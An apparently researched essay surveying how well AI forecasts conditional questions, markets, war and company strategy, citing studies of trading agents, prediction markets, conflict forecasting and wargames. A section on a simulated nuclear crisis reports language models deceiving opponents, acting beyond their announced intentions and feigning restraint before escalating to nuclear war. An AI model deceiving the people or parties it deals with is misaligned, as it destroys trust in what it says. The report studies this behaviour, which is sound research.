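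AI may be worse at conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, seemingly because they didn't fully grasp the idea. The experts he spoke to in November 2026, who were preparing a better test, thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions and expected gradual improvement. The older result is weak evidence about current systems, because the systems of 2025 also did badly on ordinary questions by the standards of 2026.

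Conditional forecasts are also much harder to score. A government that considers ten policies will adopt one, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the other nine were right. The problem is worse if the government follows the forecasts. A forecaster who wrongly believes that negotiations always fail will advise against them, and the mistake will never show up in the record.

Even the forecasts that do get a score may answer the wrong question. Suppose a government faces equal numbers of serious and mild crises over the island, and usually warns its neighbour only when a crisis looks serious:

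| | How often the government warns | Chance of seizure after a warning | Chance of seizure without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious crisis** | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| **Mild crisis** | 20% | 5% | 10% |

A warning lowers the chance that the neighbour seizes the island from 40% to 30% in a serious crisis, and from 10% to 5% in a less serious one. But four in five warnings come in serious crises, while only one in five crises without a warning is serious. The neighbour therefore seizes the island after 25% of warnings (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%) and in 16% of crises without one (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). A forecaster who gives these two probabilities will be perfectly calibrated, but a minister who relies on them will stop issuing warnings, even though warnings reduce the danger in both kinds of crisis.

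The minister needs to know how warnings affect the chance of a seizure. The neighbour would seize the island in 17.5% of crises if the government always warned, and in 25% if it never did. But as long as the government kept to its old habits, a forecaster who gave 17.5% as the chance of a seizure after a warning would get a worse Brier score than one who gave 25%, because the score measures forecasts against what happens, even though 17.5% is the more useful answer for the minister.

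One remedy is to ask about serious and mild crises separately, which recovers the correct effects in this example. Real cases have many more background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people, but Alexander notes that an AI system could go through them all at modest cost. At least one company already tries something like this, though he knows of no study of how well it works. The method can work only if the forecaster can see the conditions that matter. If the neighbour's real intentions drive both the warnings and the seizures, and the neighbour hides them, asking more questions won't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the intentions.

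To get around the missing outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point to see directly what the decision caused. They can then measure how much less accurate AI systems are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander thinks the difference may be similar in the real world, even though it is harder to forecast overall.

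In a strategic situation, the effects of an action may also change once somebody acts on a forecast of them. The neighbour in the example takes warnings seriously partly because the government seldom issues them in mild crises. If the government follows its forecaster's advice and warns every time, the neighbour can no longer take a warning as a sign that the government considers the matter serious, and may begin to ignore warnings. The 30% and 5% figures were correct before the government acted on the forecast, but they may no longer hold afterwards.

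## Financial markets: predictions that lose value once acted on

A trader who acts on a forecast changes the price. Suppose a share sells for $100, and a trader correctly expects it to be worth $110 after tomorrow's profit report. Suppose also that buying 1,000 shares raises the price by $1. The trader buys until the price reaches $110, pays an average of $105 for 10,000 shares and makes $50,000. A second trader who reaches the same forecast a minute later finds the price already at $110 and makes nothing.

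The second trader's forecast that the share is worth $110 is as accurate as the first trader's, and trading only brought the price to that level sooner. But the profitable forecast, that the price will rise by 10% tomorrow, is no longer true. Secrecy helps a trader less than it helps a political campaign, because the trader's own orders move the price.

### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, to show what happens when everyone is forecasting everyone else. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes only if they expect fewer than 60. They know only how many people came in past weeks.

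If all 100 people forecast an attendance of 35, they all go. If they all forecast 70, nobody does. So no forecasting rule can stay right once everyone uses it. An election forecaster can publish a figure that still comes true, because voters respond to forecasts gradually, but here attendance drops from everyone to no one at a forecast of 60.

In a simulation, Arthur gave each person a random handful of simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept swinging, but its average always settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, though which rules were in use kept changing. Cycles didn't last. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier,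 they stayed at home and broke the pattern.

Arthur doubted that cleverer rules would make much difference. That is plausible if everyone gets them, but the simulation did not include one person with cleverer rules among 99 with simple ones. Nothing in the simulation is random after the start, so an outsider who knew everybody's rules could calculate next week's attendance and go only on uncrowded nights. One extra customer would hardly affect the crowd, so the method would stop working only if many others adopted it.

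### Why some profit has to remain

If trading removed all the profit from information, nobody would pay to collect it, so prices couldn't reflect it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. Some traders pay to learn part of what a share will return, and the others see only its price. When the informed traders learn good news, they buy, and the others can infer some of the news from the rising price. But the price also moves with random changes in the supply of shares, so the others can't tell exactly what the informed traders know.

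As more people pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, and more traders share the remaining profit. This continues until the profit from being informed only covers the cost of the information. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are always slightly wrong.

In the model, cheaper or better information makes prices more accurate, so cheap AI research should make them more accurate too. The firm with the best AI could still profit. All traders in the model can buy the same information for the same fee, but a firm that could get it for a tenth of what its rivals pay would keep the difference.

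### What happens to published patterns

Finance journals offer a good test of how fast a known pattern fades, because each publication date shows roughly when many traders learned of one. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. One example is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For most predictors, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. They then compared three periods:

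| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| Between the end of the study's data and publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff estimated that each predictor's returns were, on average, 26% lower than in its earlier record before publication and 58% lower after it. Researchers who try enough variables will find some that worked only by luck and won't keep working on new data, but this can explain at most the first 26%. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. In support of this, trading in the affected stocks increased after publication, and returns fell less where stocks were risky or expensive to trade.

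The average pattern therefore lost more than half of its return but did not disappear. Part of the remaining return persists because trading costs deter investors from exploiting it. Some of it may also be payment for taking a risk, which investors would still demand after reading the paper.

### Trading on language models

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, looked for similar decay in an AI-based strategy. They asked language models whether headlines published after the models' training data ended were good or bad news for 4,123 US stocks. On about 90% of days, GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the market's first reaction, which comes too soon to trade on. Prices then tended to drift the same way for another day or two, especially for small companies and bad news. Buying stocks with good overnight news and betting against those with bad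 news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Only traders with very low costs, such as the firms that quote prices to everyone else, could have collected that return.

Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the decline with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's return above that of a safe investment by how much the return fluctuates. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They call this "suggestive evidence" that the spread of language models is making markets more efficient. The timing fits only partly, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so its popularity can't explain the first and largest drop.

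Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put a number on how much AI speeds up the decay. In their model, a pattern's profits halve every

ln 2 ÷ (θ + δ) months

where θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade anyway, and δ is the extra decay from AI systems trading on similar predictions. With θ at 0.012 and no AI, profits halve about every 58 months. At what Meng and Chen take to be current levels of AI use, they halve every 18 months. An investor who needed two years to find and test a pattern would then catch it with 40% of its profit left, instead of 75%. But the 18 months comes from the model's assumptions, including how alike the AI systems' predictions are, and the tests use simulated portfolios and funds. Nobody has yet measured such an acceleration in real markets.

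By 2026, widely available models seem to have had little edge left in large US stocks. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), six models traded 56 of these stocks in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. None of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant "alpha", the return left over after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. In the median run, the market and those styles accounted for 78% of the return. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average when compared with buying or selling a random stock from the same sector on the same day, where chance would give the 50th.

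This doesn't directly contradict Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found the most drift in small companies. Wang's models also traded only once a week, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. Returns vary so much that a modest edge could go unnoticed. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random numbers ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart.

Wang also shows how easily a timing error can make a losing rule look profitable in a test. One simple rule buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade in 2026. Many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test had the rule trading on news that had not yet been published. With the correct times, it lost 0.067% per trade.

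Memory can have the same effect. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents built on five models, which decided whether to trade before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 sharp price falls on bad news. None did better than buying every time. A Gemini-based agent gained 0.326% per announcement when the company was named and the announcement came before the model's training data ended, but it lost 0.255% on later ones.

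### Whether AI beats market prices

Prediction markets allow a more direct comparison, because their prices are forecasts. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

On ForecastBench's market questions, almost no forecaster improves on the market price. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices in August 2026 and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, two looked better, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters. Chance alone would produce about two such results if none of the roughly 90 forecasters that were not clearly worse than the market had any real skill beyond it.

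Still, other people had singled out those two from the list of 527 before Dominus ran the tests, so it is fair to test them separately, which gives p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The standard was also slightly higher than it sounds, because the scoring used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price forecasters saw. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 69 scored above the estimated result of copying the older price, though some must have been lucky. The results show that beating the market is rare but leave open whether the best AI can do it.

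Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, used harder questions in *AIA Forecaster*. They took 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, and asked their AI system about each one at five dates without showing it the price. The market's Brier score was 0.1106 and the AI's was 0.1258, so the market was more accurate. But a weighted average, with about a third of the weight on the AI and the rest on the market, scored better than either, at 0.106, because the AI's forecasts contained information that was missing from the price. In a later live test, the AI scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, but with only 64 questions the difference could easily be luck.

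A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money trading in it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, a price of 50 cents and a forecast of 90%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, but the forecaster still correctly buys and gains an average of 10 cents per contract.

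Their general result shows when this works. Let p be the forecast, q the price and t the true probability. If the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells when that number is negative, the expected profit before costs is

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets measures how much more accurate the forecast is than the price, using squared error. The last term is never negative. So anyone who is more accurate than the market on average makes money by betting in proportion to their disagreement with the price, and a less accurate forecaster can too if the disagreements are large enough. By the same algebra, the positive weight on the Bridgewater system means such bets would have made money on those questions, before costs.

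Trading costs can easily reverse that. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, exchanges charge fees, and large orders move the price. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for the research arm of the exchange Kalshi, report encouraging returns from a month of real trading with their rule. General models allowed to choose their own bets did much worse. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six such models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days early in 2026, and the models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, a rival exchange where the same models could choose among far more markets, they lost 1.1% on average over a shorter period. Models that did more research did no better.

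Some firms with specialised systems report very different results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander recounts one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another firm, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose. Alexander believes them, though he notes that the stock market result could be luck. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about it. If the accounts are accurate, some AI systems beat market prices, at least in markets too small to attract large professional firms.

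### An edge over other traders

Alexander asked the first founder whether the AI could multiply its money by the same factor in the next seven months. The founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Each opportunity disappeared as the AI used it, but the AI had still made $2 million by getting to them first.

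A stable law of prices would keep predicting profitable price changes after everyone knew it. The El Farol problem and the weakening of predictors after publication are good evidence against most such laws, and greater intelligence would not create them. To have an edge over others, though, a trader needs only a steady supply of patterns they haven't found yet.

Suppose a new pattern earns $1 million a month at first and its profits halve every 18 months. It earns about $26 million in total. A firm that finds two such patterns a year will eventually average about $4.3 million a month, and a firm that finds eight will average about $17 million. If more competition makes profits halve every nine months, both firms' incomes halve, but the faster firm still earns four times as much. Faster decay may widen the gap if the slower firm starts to find patterns that others have already used up.

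The edge lasts only until rivals get the same ability. Anyone can use a public language model to read headlines, which may be why Wang's agents gained nothing from doing so. A firm with a much better private system could stay ahead for longer, but its profits would still depend on how much money other people had bet at wrong prices. Alexander writes that in small markets a skilled bettor can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, but it can't increase the amount available to win from each one.

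## War and surprise attack: few examples and opponents who deceive

A government can't rehearse a major war the way a trading firm can try an idea on thousands of trades and drop it if it loses money. Its enemy also has every reason to hide or fake the evidence it needs. Weisiger, a political scientist, and Brenner both conclude from this that AI will help less in war than many people expect. Weisiger argues mainly that capable enemies avoid being predictable, while Brenner puts more weight on the evidence, which is often missing or false when a surprise attack is coming.

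### The Ardennes gamble

Weisiger's main example of why even a perfect intelligence would often lose is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, a gamble that succeeded. The Germans attacked the Netherlands and Belgium, and the best French and British forces moved north to meet them. The main German force then came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, further south, and cut off those Allied forces. If the Allied generals had recognised the plan sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they might have encircled the attackers instead. Weisiger thinks that an AI could have found the best gamble available to Germany, but that it could still have failed.

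Some invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose Germany's chance of winning the campaign depends on both sides' choices like this:

| | Allied reserves go north | Allied reserves cover the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|
| **Main German attack in the north** | 30% | 50% |
| **Main German attack through the Ardennes** | 90% | 10% |

In equilibrium, Germany attacks through the Ardennes one time in five, the Allies cover it three times in five, and Germany wins 42% of the time. If the Allies play their equilibrium strategy, Germany can't raise its chance of winning by reasoning more.

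But suppose the German planners correctly judge that the Allies are 80% likely to go north. The Ardennes attack then wins 74% of the time and an attack in the north wins 34%, so choosing the Ardennes raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points. It still fails about one time in four, so Weisiger is right that reasoning couldn't have made it safe. A deception that makes the Allies 95% likely to go north raises its chance of winning to 86%. Better judgement gains little against an enemy who is hard to predict, but the Allied command of 1940 was not hard to predict. Better judgement would also have helped the Allies, who lost partly because they recognised the main attack too late.

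Other parts of Weisiger's case have little to do with prediction. Modern firepower destroys forces that mass, and defenders who disperse, hide and trade ground for time are very hard to break through. An AI might find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even that route to bring heavy losses. This would be true even if the attacker knew the position of every gun, so it limits what any plan can achieve, however good the forecast.

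### Missing photographs and unlikely attacks

In 1962 the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, because officials disagreed about the dangers of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. In Lawfare, Brenner argues that an AI that had learned only from past cases would tend to make the same mistake. Developers can generate artificial data to fill gaps, but those data are modeled on the same past cases.

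Human analysts made this error, and a machine would have lacked the same photographs. A good forecaster would also have distinguished "this has no precedent" from "this won't happen". If it had put the chance of missiles at 5%, the forecast would look bad in hindsight, but a 5% chance of nuclear missiles so close to Florida is a strong reason to send a plane. The forecast still might not have ended the disagreement about the flights.

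A learned system can sometimes foresee a break with routine. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne describes asking a language model about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Its training data ended in the summer of 2021, months before the invasion. In nine runs out of ten, it rated an invasion "likely", meaning a chance of roughly 60% to 79%. But this is only one question, and Payne chose it after the invasion. He didn't report how often the model would also have called an invasion likely when none took place. Russia had also seized Crimea in 2014, so the invasion had more precedent than missiles in Cuba.

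The other difficulty Brenner raises is Handel's paradox. The riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and the less risky it therefore becomes. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner writes that developers can train an AI to consider the paradox but can't eliminate it.

In the Ardennes table, though, the paradox has a stable solution. The Allies usually cover the Ardennes, which is why Germany seldom attacks there. If they stopped, it would become the best place to attack. A sensible defender therefore keeps some protection against attacks that look foolish, and accepts that one will occasionally succeed. An AI can work this out, and it can run the improbable wargame with almost no effort.

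A correct warning helps only if someone believes it. Before the 1973 war, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Brenner doubts that AI can persuade people whose minds are closed, and adds that if all of a government's AI systems agreed with one another, surprise would become more likely. An enemy with a copy of the same model could even use it to find the attack it rated least likely, much as the people who beat KataGo first searched a public copy for weaknesses.

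### Traces and habits

The evidence in 1973 existed because an army, unlike a footballer taking a penalty, can't choose at the last second. It spends weeks moving fuel, bridges and troops towards the place it will attack. A government could choose its plan at random, using the equilibrium odds, but this would protect the plan only until the preparations began to reveal it. A machine that can read every satellite image and intercepted message may notice those preparations earlier than a human staff would. The enemy can fake preparations elsewhere, but convincing fakes require real trucks and soldiers.

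People also choose badly when they try to be unpredictable. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of a Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their resources among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. In these tournaments, each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Any fixed plan loses to some other plan, so equilibrium play has to be random. In the tournament with only human players, 55% of the 205 plans put more than 11 trips into exactly five states, and 62% of the numbers people chose ended in 0, 1 or 2. An opponent who knew these habits could prepare for them.

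The language models were even more predictable than the people. When they submitted as many plans as the people did, 85% of their numbers ended in 0, 1 or 2, and people took all of the top ten places. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and had no chance to practise. The rules are simple enough for models to train by self-play, which would probably remove such habits. The human players were individuals, mostly students and employees, and a general staff might do better or worse. But the tournament suggests that real opponents are easier to predict than perfectly random ones would be.

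### Measured forecasts of armed conflict

Forecasts of armed conflict, which researchers can check against counts of deaths, have been much better at predicting where fighting will continue than where it will start. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that in an earlier competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

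Part of the reason is that deaths are rare. A country has no deaths from such conflicts in 87% of months, and a map square about 55 kilometres across has none in 99%. The safest single guess is therefore almost always zero, even when a country is close to war. An average can also hide the danger, because a forecast of 1.2 deaths might mean that one or two people will probably die, or that there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 teams to forecast the probabilities of different death tolls for each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

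Newer methods may at least raise fewer false alarms. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS, a leading public early-warning system, predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, largely by spreading the previous year's deaths over neighbouring squares. A model called ShapeFinder predicted more than seven deaths in each of eight squares, and seven squares actually had that many. This is a single example from an existing conflict, and ShapeFinder's eight squares may not include the seven where those deaths occurred.

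Language models that answer from memory have done badly. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two older ones on whether conflicts would escalate. In seven countries with little news coverage, Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases, although it happened in only 53. GPT-4o was more selective, but only 22% of its warnings were right, while random warnings would have been right 25% of the time. These results are little evidence about the systems that matched professional forecasters in 2026, because those systems search the news before answering and are built on much better models.

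Brenner expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, and claims only that it won't eliminate strategic surprise. Results like these can't refute such a modest claim. They also don't show how much rarer surprises might become, because they mostly concern wars in which nobody was trying to fool the forecaster.

### Deception in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with both sides trying to deceive each other. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time,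 and occasionally an accident made an action more violent than its player had intended.

When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents failed to adapt, even though the game showed them a record of play in which the pattern was visible. Payne hadn't told the models to deceive, and thinks they probably learned to do so from human writing. But the game made deception an obvious option by asking for the announcement and the action separately.

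The models were also good at predicting one another until a deadline changed the incentives. Leaving out games between copies of the same model, the results were:

| | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

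Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its opponents learned they could safely push it. With a deadline, it sometimes stayed restrained until shortly before time ran out. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and on the 19th Gemini predicted it would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Its announcement that turn was accurate, but under the rules, it was revealed only afterwards. The surprise came from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, and Payne can't say whether it had planned this.

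Gemini had noted in another game that such bluffing might mask a real strike, but still predicted something milder. It made much the same mistake as the CIA's analysts in 1962, relying on past behaviour when the reasons for that behaviour had changed. These games show that AI systems can deceive capable opponents and be deceived by them. Since no people played, the games don't show whether an AI would beat an experienced human leader.

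### Language models and human experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did include people in *Human vs. Machine*, though the models they used are now several generations old. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the US president in an imagined crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats had approached an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the second half of the game, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In separate games, language models simulated teams in the same situation.

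GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts in some respects, and their choices hardly changed when their instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action was best, so it measured how closely the models resembled experts, not how capable they were. GPT-3.5 was the weakest model but matched the experts on the most actions, which suggests that resemblance and ability are different.

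A newer test has the same limitation. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes 151 nuclear-policy scenarios that the company and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put to eight leading models. In the crisis scenarios, some models recommended a nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8%. When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for just 43% of questions on average. This inconsistency makes a model hard to predict, but it doesn't make it a good player of mixed strategies. Nobody chose the odds with which these models vary their answers, whereas Moriarty had worked out the odds that would protect him.

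The models' behaviour also depends heavily on how designers set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move, while Payne's chose from a list, so the aims may not explain all of the difference between the two studies. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also found that the structure of a game changed how often models went to war, although early war remained common throughout.

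None of these studies had models compete directly against human experts with a clear measure of who did better, so they provide almost no evidence on whether AI is a better strategist than an experienced general.

### Speed

An AI might gain more from acting quickly than from predicting further ahead. In *AI as Strategist*, a chapter listed by the research organisation RAND, Mazarr (2026) imagines governments whose AI agents make dozens of moves a day against each other in search of an advantage, while human leaders struggle to keep up. Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another in various strategic scenarios, and found that even models that recognised the risks of escalation could slide towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he used few scenarios and models.

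Weisiger accepts that speed could bring advantages, such as swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences, but expects opponents to catch up. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and nets. But as in financial markets, an advantage that fades can still be worth having for a side that keeps finding new ones. Suppose each army introduces one new drone tactic a month, and one army takes three months to counter each tactic while the other takes one month. At any time, the slower army faces three tactics it can't yet stop, and the faster army faces one.

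The faster army still has to wait for equipment. If the counter to a drone is a new kind of jammer, an AI might design it in a day, but a factory would still have to build thousands. Weisiger expects such an army to lose machines quickly and to depend on how fast it can replace them. Speed should therefore matter most where a new tactic needs only new software. Weisiger considers cyberattacks the area where AI is most likely to far outperform people, although the most critical systems may have no outside connection to attack. Examples are also easier to get for cyberattacks, because an attacker can often practise on a copy of the software it wants to break into.

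### From simulations to real wars

A war simulation can supply as many examples as anyone wants, but its designers decide which strategies work. In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action on a turn generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. That may help explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions available. A real government that escalates may lose its allies or its next election, so a strategy that wins Payne's game could be disastrous for it.

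More open-ended games use a language model instead of fixed rules to decide what happens. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the game. A plan might succeed because it sounds convincing to a model trained on the same books as the player. Matlin thinks such games are useful for exposing an AI's failures, but that an AI that passes them isn't necessarily safe to rely on.

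Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even perfect imitation of human players wouldn't be enough, because people behave more strangely in real life than in a wargame. League and Dawson note that players, who know they will go home afterwards even if they start a nuclear war, have a strong bias towards action that real leaders don't have.

There are too few real wars to check simulations against. Few governments fight ten major wars in a century, and even ten would hardly distinguish an excellent strategist from an average one, because a strategist with an even chance of winning each war would win at least six of the ten 38% of the time.

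There are even fewer examples of nuclear crises between great powers. Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of his games, while no real crisis of this kind has ended in nuclear use. But if there have been ten serious crises, each with a 26% chance of nuclear war, all ten would still have ended without it about one time in twenty. The real risk may have been far lower, but ten peaceful endings can't show how leaders would behave under pressures as extreme as those in Payne's games.

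## The AI chief executive: whether unpredictability limits a strategic advantage

Running a company combines many of the difficulties of war and markets. Rivals react and hide their plans, a decision can take years to show results, and nobody can go back to test a different one. In 2022 Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, used the example of a company to ask whether a very intelligent AI would have a decisive advantage over people.

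Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. They assume that the AI chief executive processes information far better than any human, but they still expect it to have only a small advantage over the human chief executive, if any.

Barak and Edelman reason that people can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its own merits as soon as it is finished, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until the firm has carried it out. They expect AI to far surpass people at work that can be judged right away, but the human-run firm gets that benefit too, so the AI-run firm can pull ahead only through better strategy.

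Barak and Edelman also contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. An adviser predicts how a decision would affect something people can check, such as market share, and leaves the choice to them. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that has no short explanation, as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of millions of possible replies. The firm would have to follow that strategy blindly until it produced results. They call this "three-dimensional chess" and doubt that it would work in the real world, because too many unforeseen events would upset such an elaborate plan.

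But an AI chief executive could revise its plans every week, as human ones do. Its advantage would then come from making many ordinary decisions slightly better. Chess gives a reason to doubt that a human with AI advisers would keep up. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that the humans probably no longer help.

### Long horizons and dead ends

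Barak and Edelman claim that the returns to information-processing skill shrink as the forecasting horizon grows. Forecast errors increase with the horizon until the best model does no better than a simple rule, such as guessing the usual weather for the time of year. They cite Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer. In their view, engineering, law and medicine fall in this middle range, and leading a company or a country lies beyond it.

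Barak and Edelman's claim that unpredictability limits AI's strategic advantage is weaker when forecasts can be revised. A firm that plans to enter a new market over ten years can predict the next quarter, act, see what happens and predict again. Much of its long plan then depends on short forecasts, where they expect AI to do well. The claim is more convincing for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting a factory that will take five years to build.

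They also claim that if a system in training is rewarded only after a long series of actions, and each action may lead to a dead end, the share of attempts that reach the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each step avoids a dead end with probability 0.99, about 37% of 100-step attempts succeed (0.99¹⁰⁰), but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The system would need about 23,000 of the longer attempts, on average, to succeed once. A firm can't make that many attempts, although a game-playing program can in a simulator.

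The result is very sensitive to the chance that each step is safe, though. If that chance is 0.999, about 37% of 1,000-step attempts succeed. A system that makes a tenth as many errors per step can therefore complete tasks ten times as long with about the same success rate. The calculation also assumes that no mistake can be undone and that the reward comes only at the end. Developers could instead reward a system for each month's profit, but that might teach it to neglect research that raises profits only later.

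Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks. Tests can measure how well those systems handle long ones.

### The test scores of Swedish leaders

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman turn to a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests with their later careers:

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
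|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, though the company heads earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

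However, the average score of people in a job reflects who gets hired and doesn't measure how much better a cleverer person would do the work. Suppose running a large company takes a talent for managing people that one man in 100 has, and that this talent is unrelated to test scores. Among 3 million men, 3,000 are in the top 0.1% of scorers, but only about 30 of them also have the talent. Most large companies would have to hire someone with a lower score, however much a higher score would improve performance. Companies using AI might not face that trade-off, because developers who managed to build both abilities into one system could copy it.

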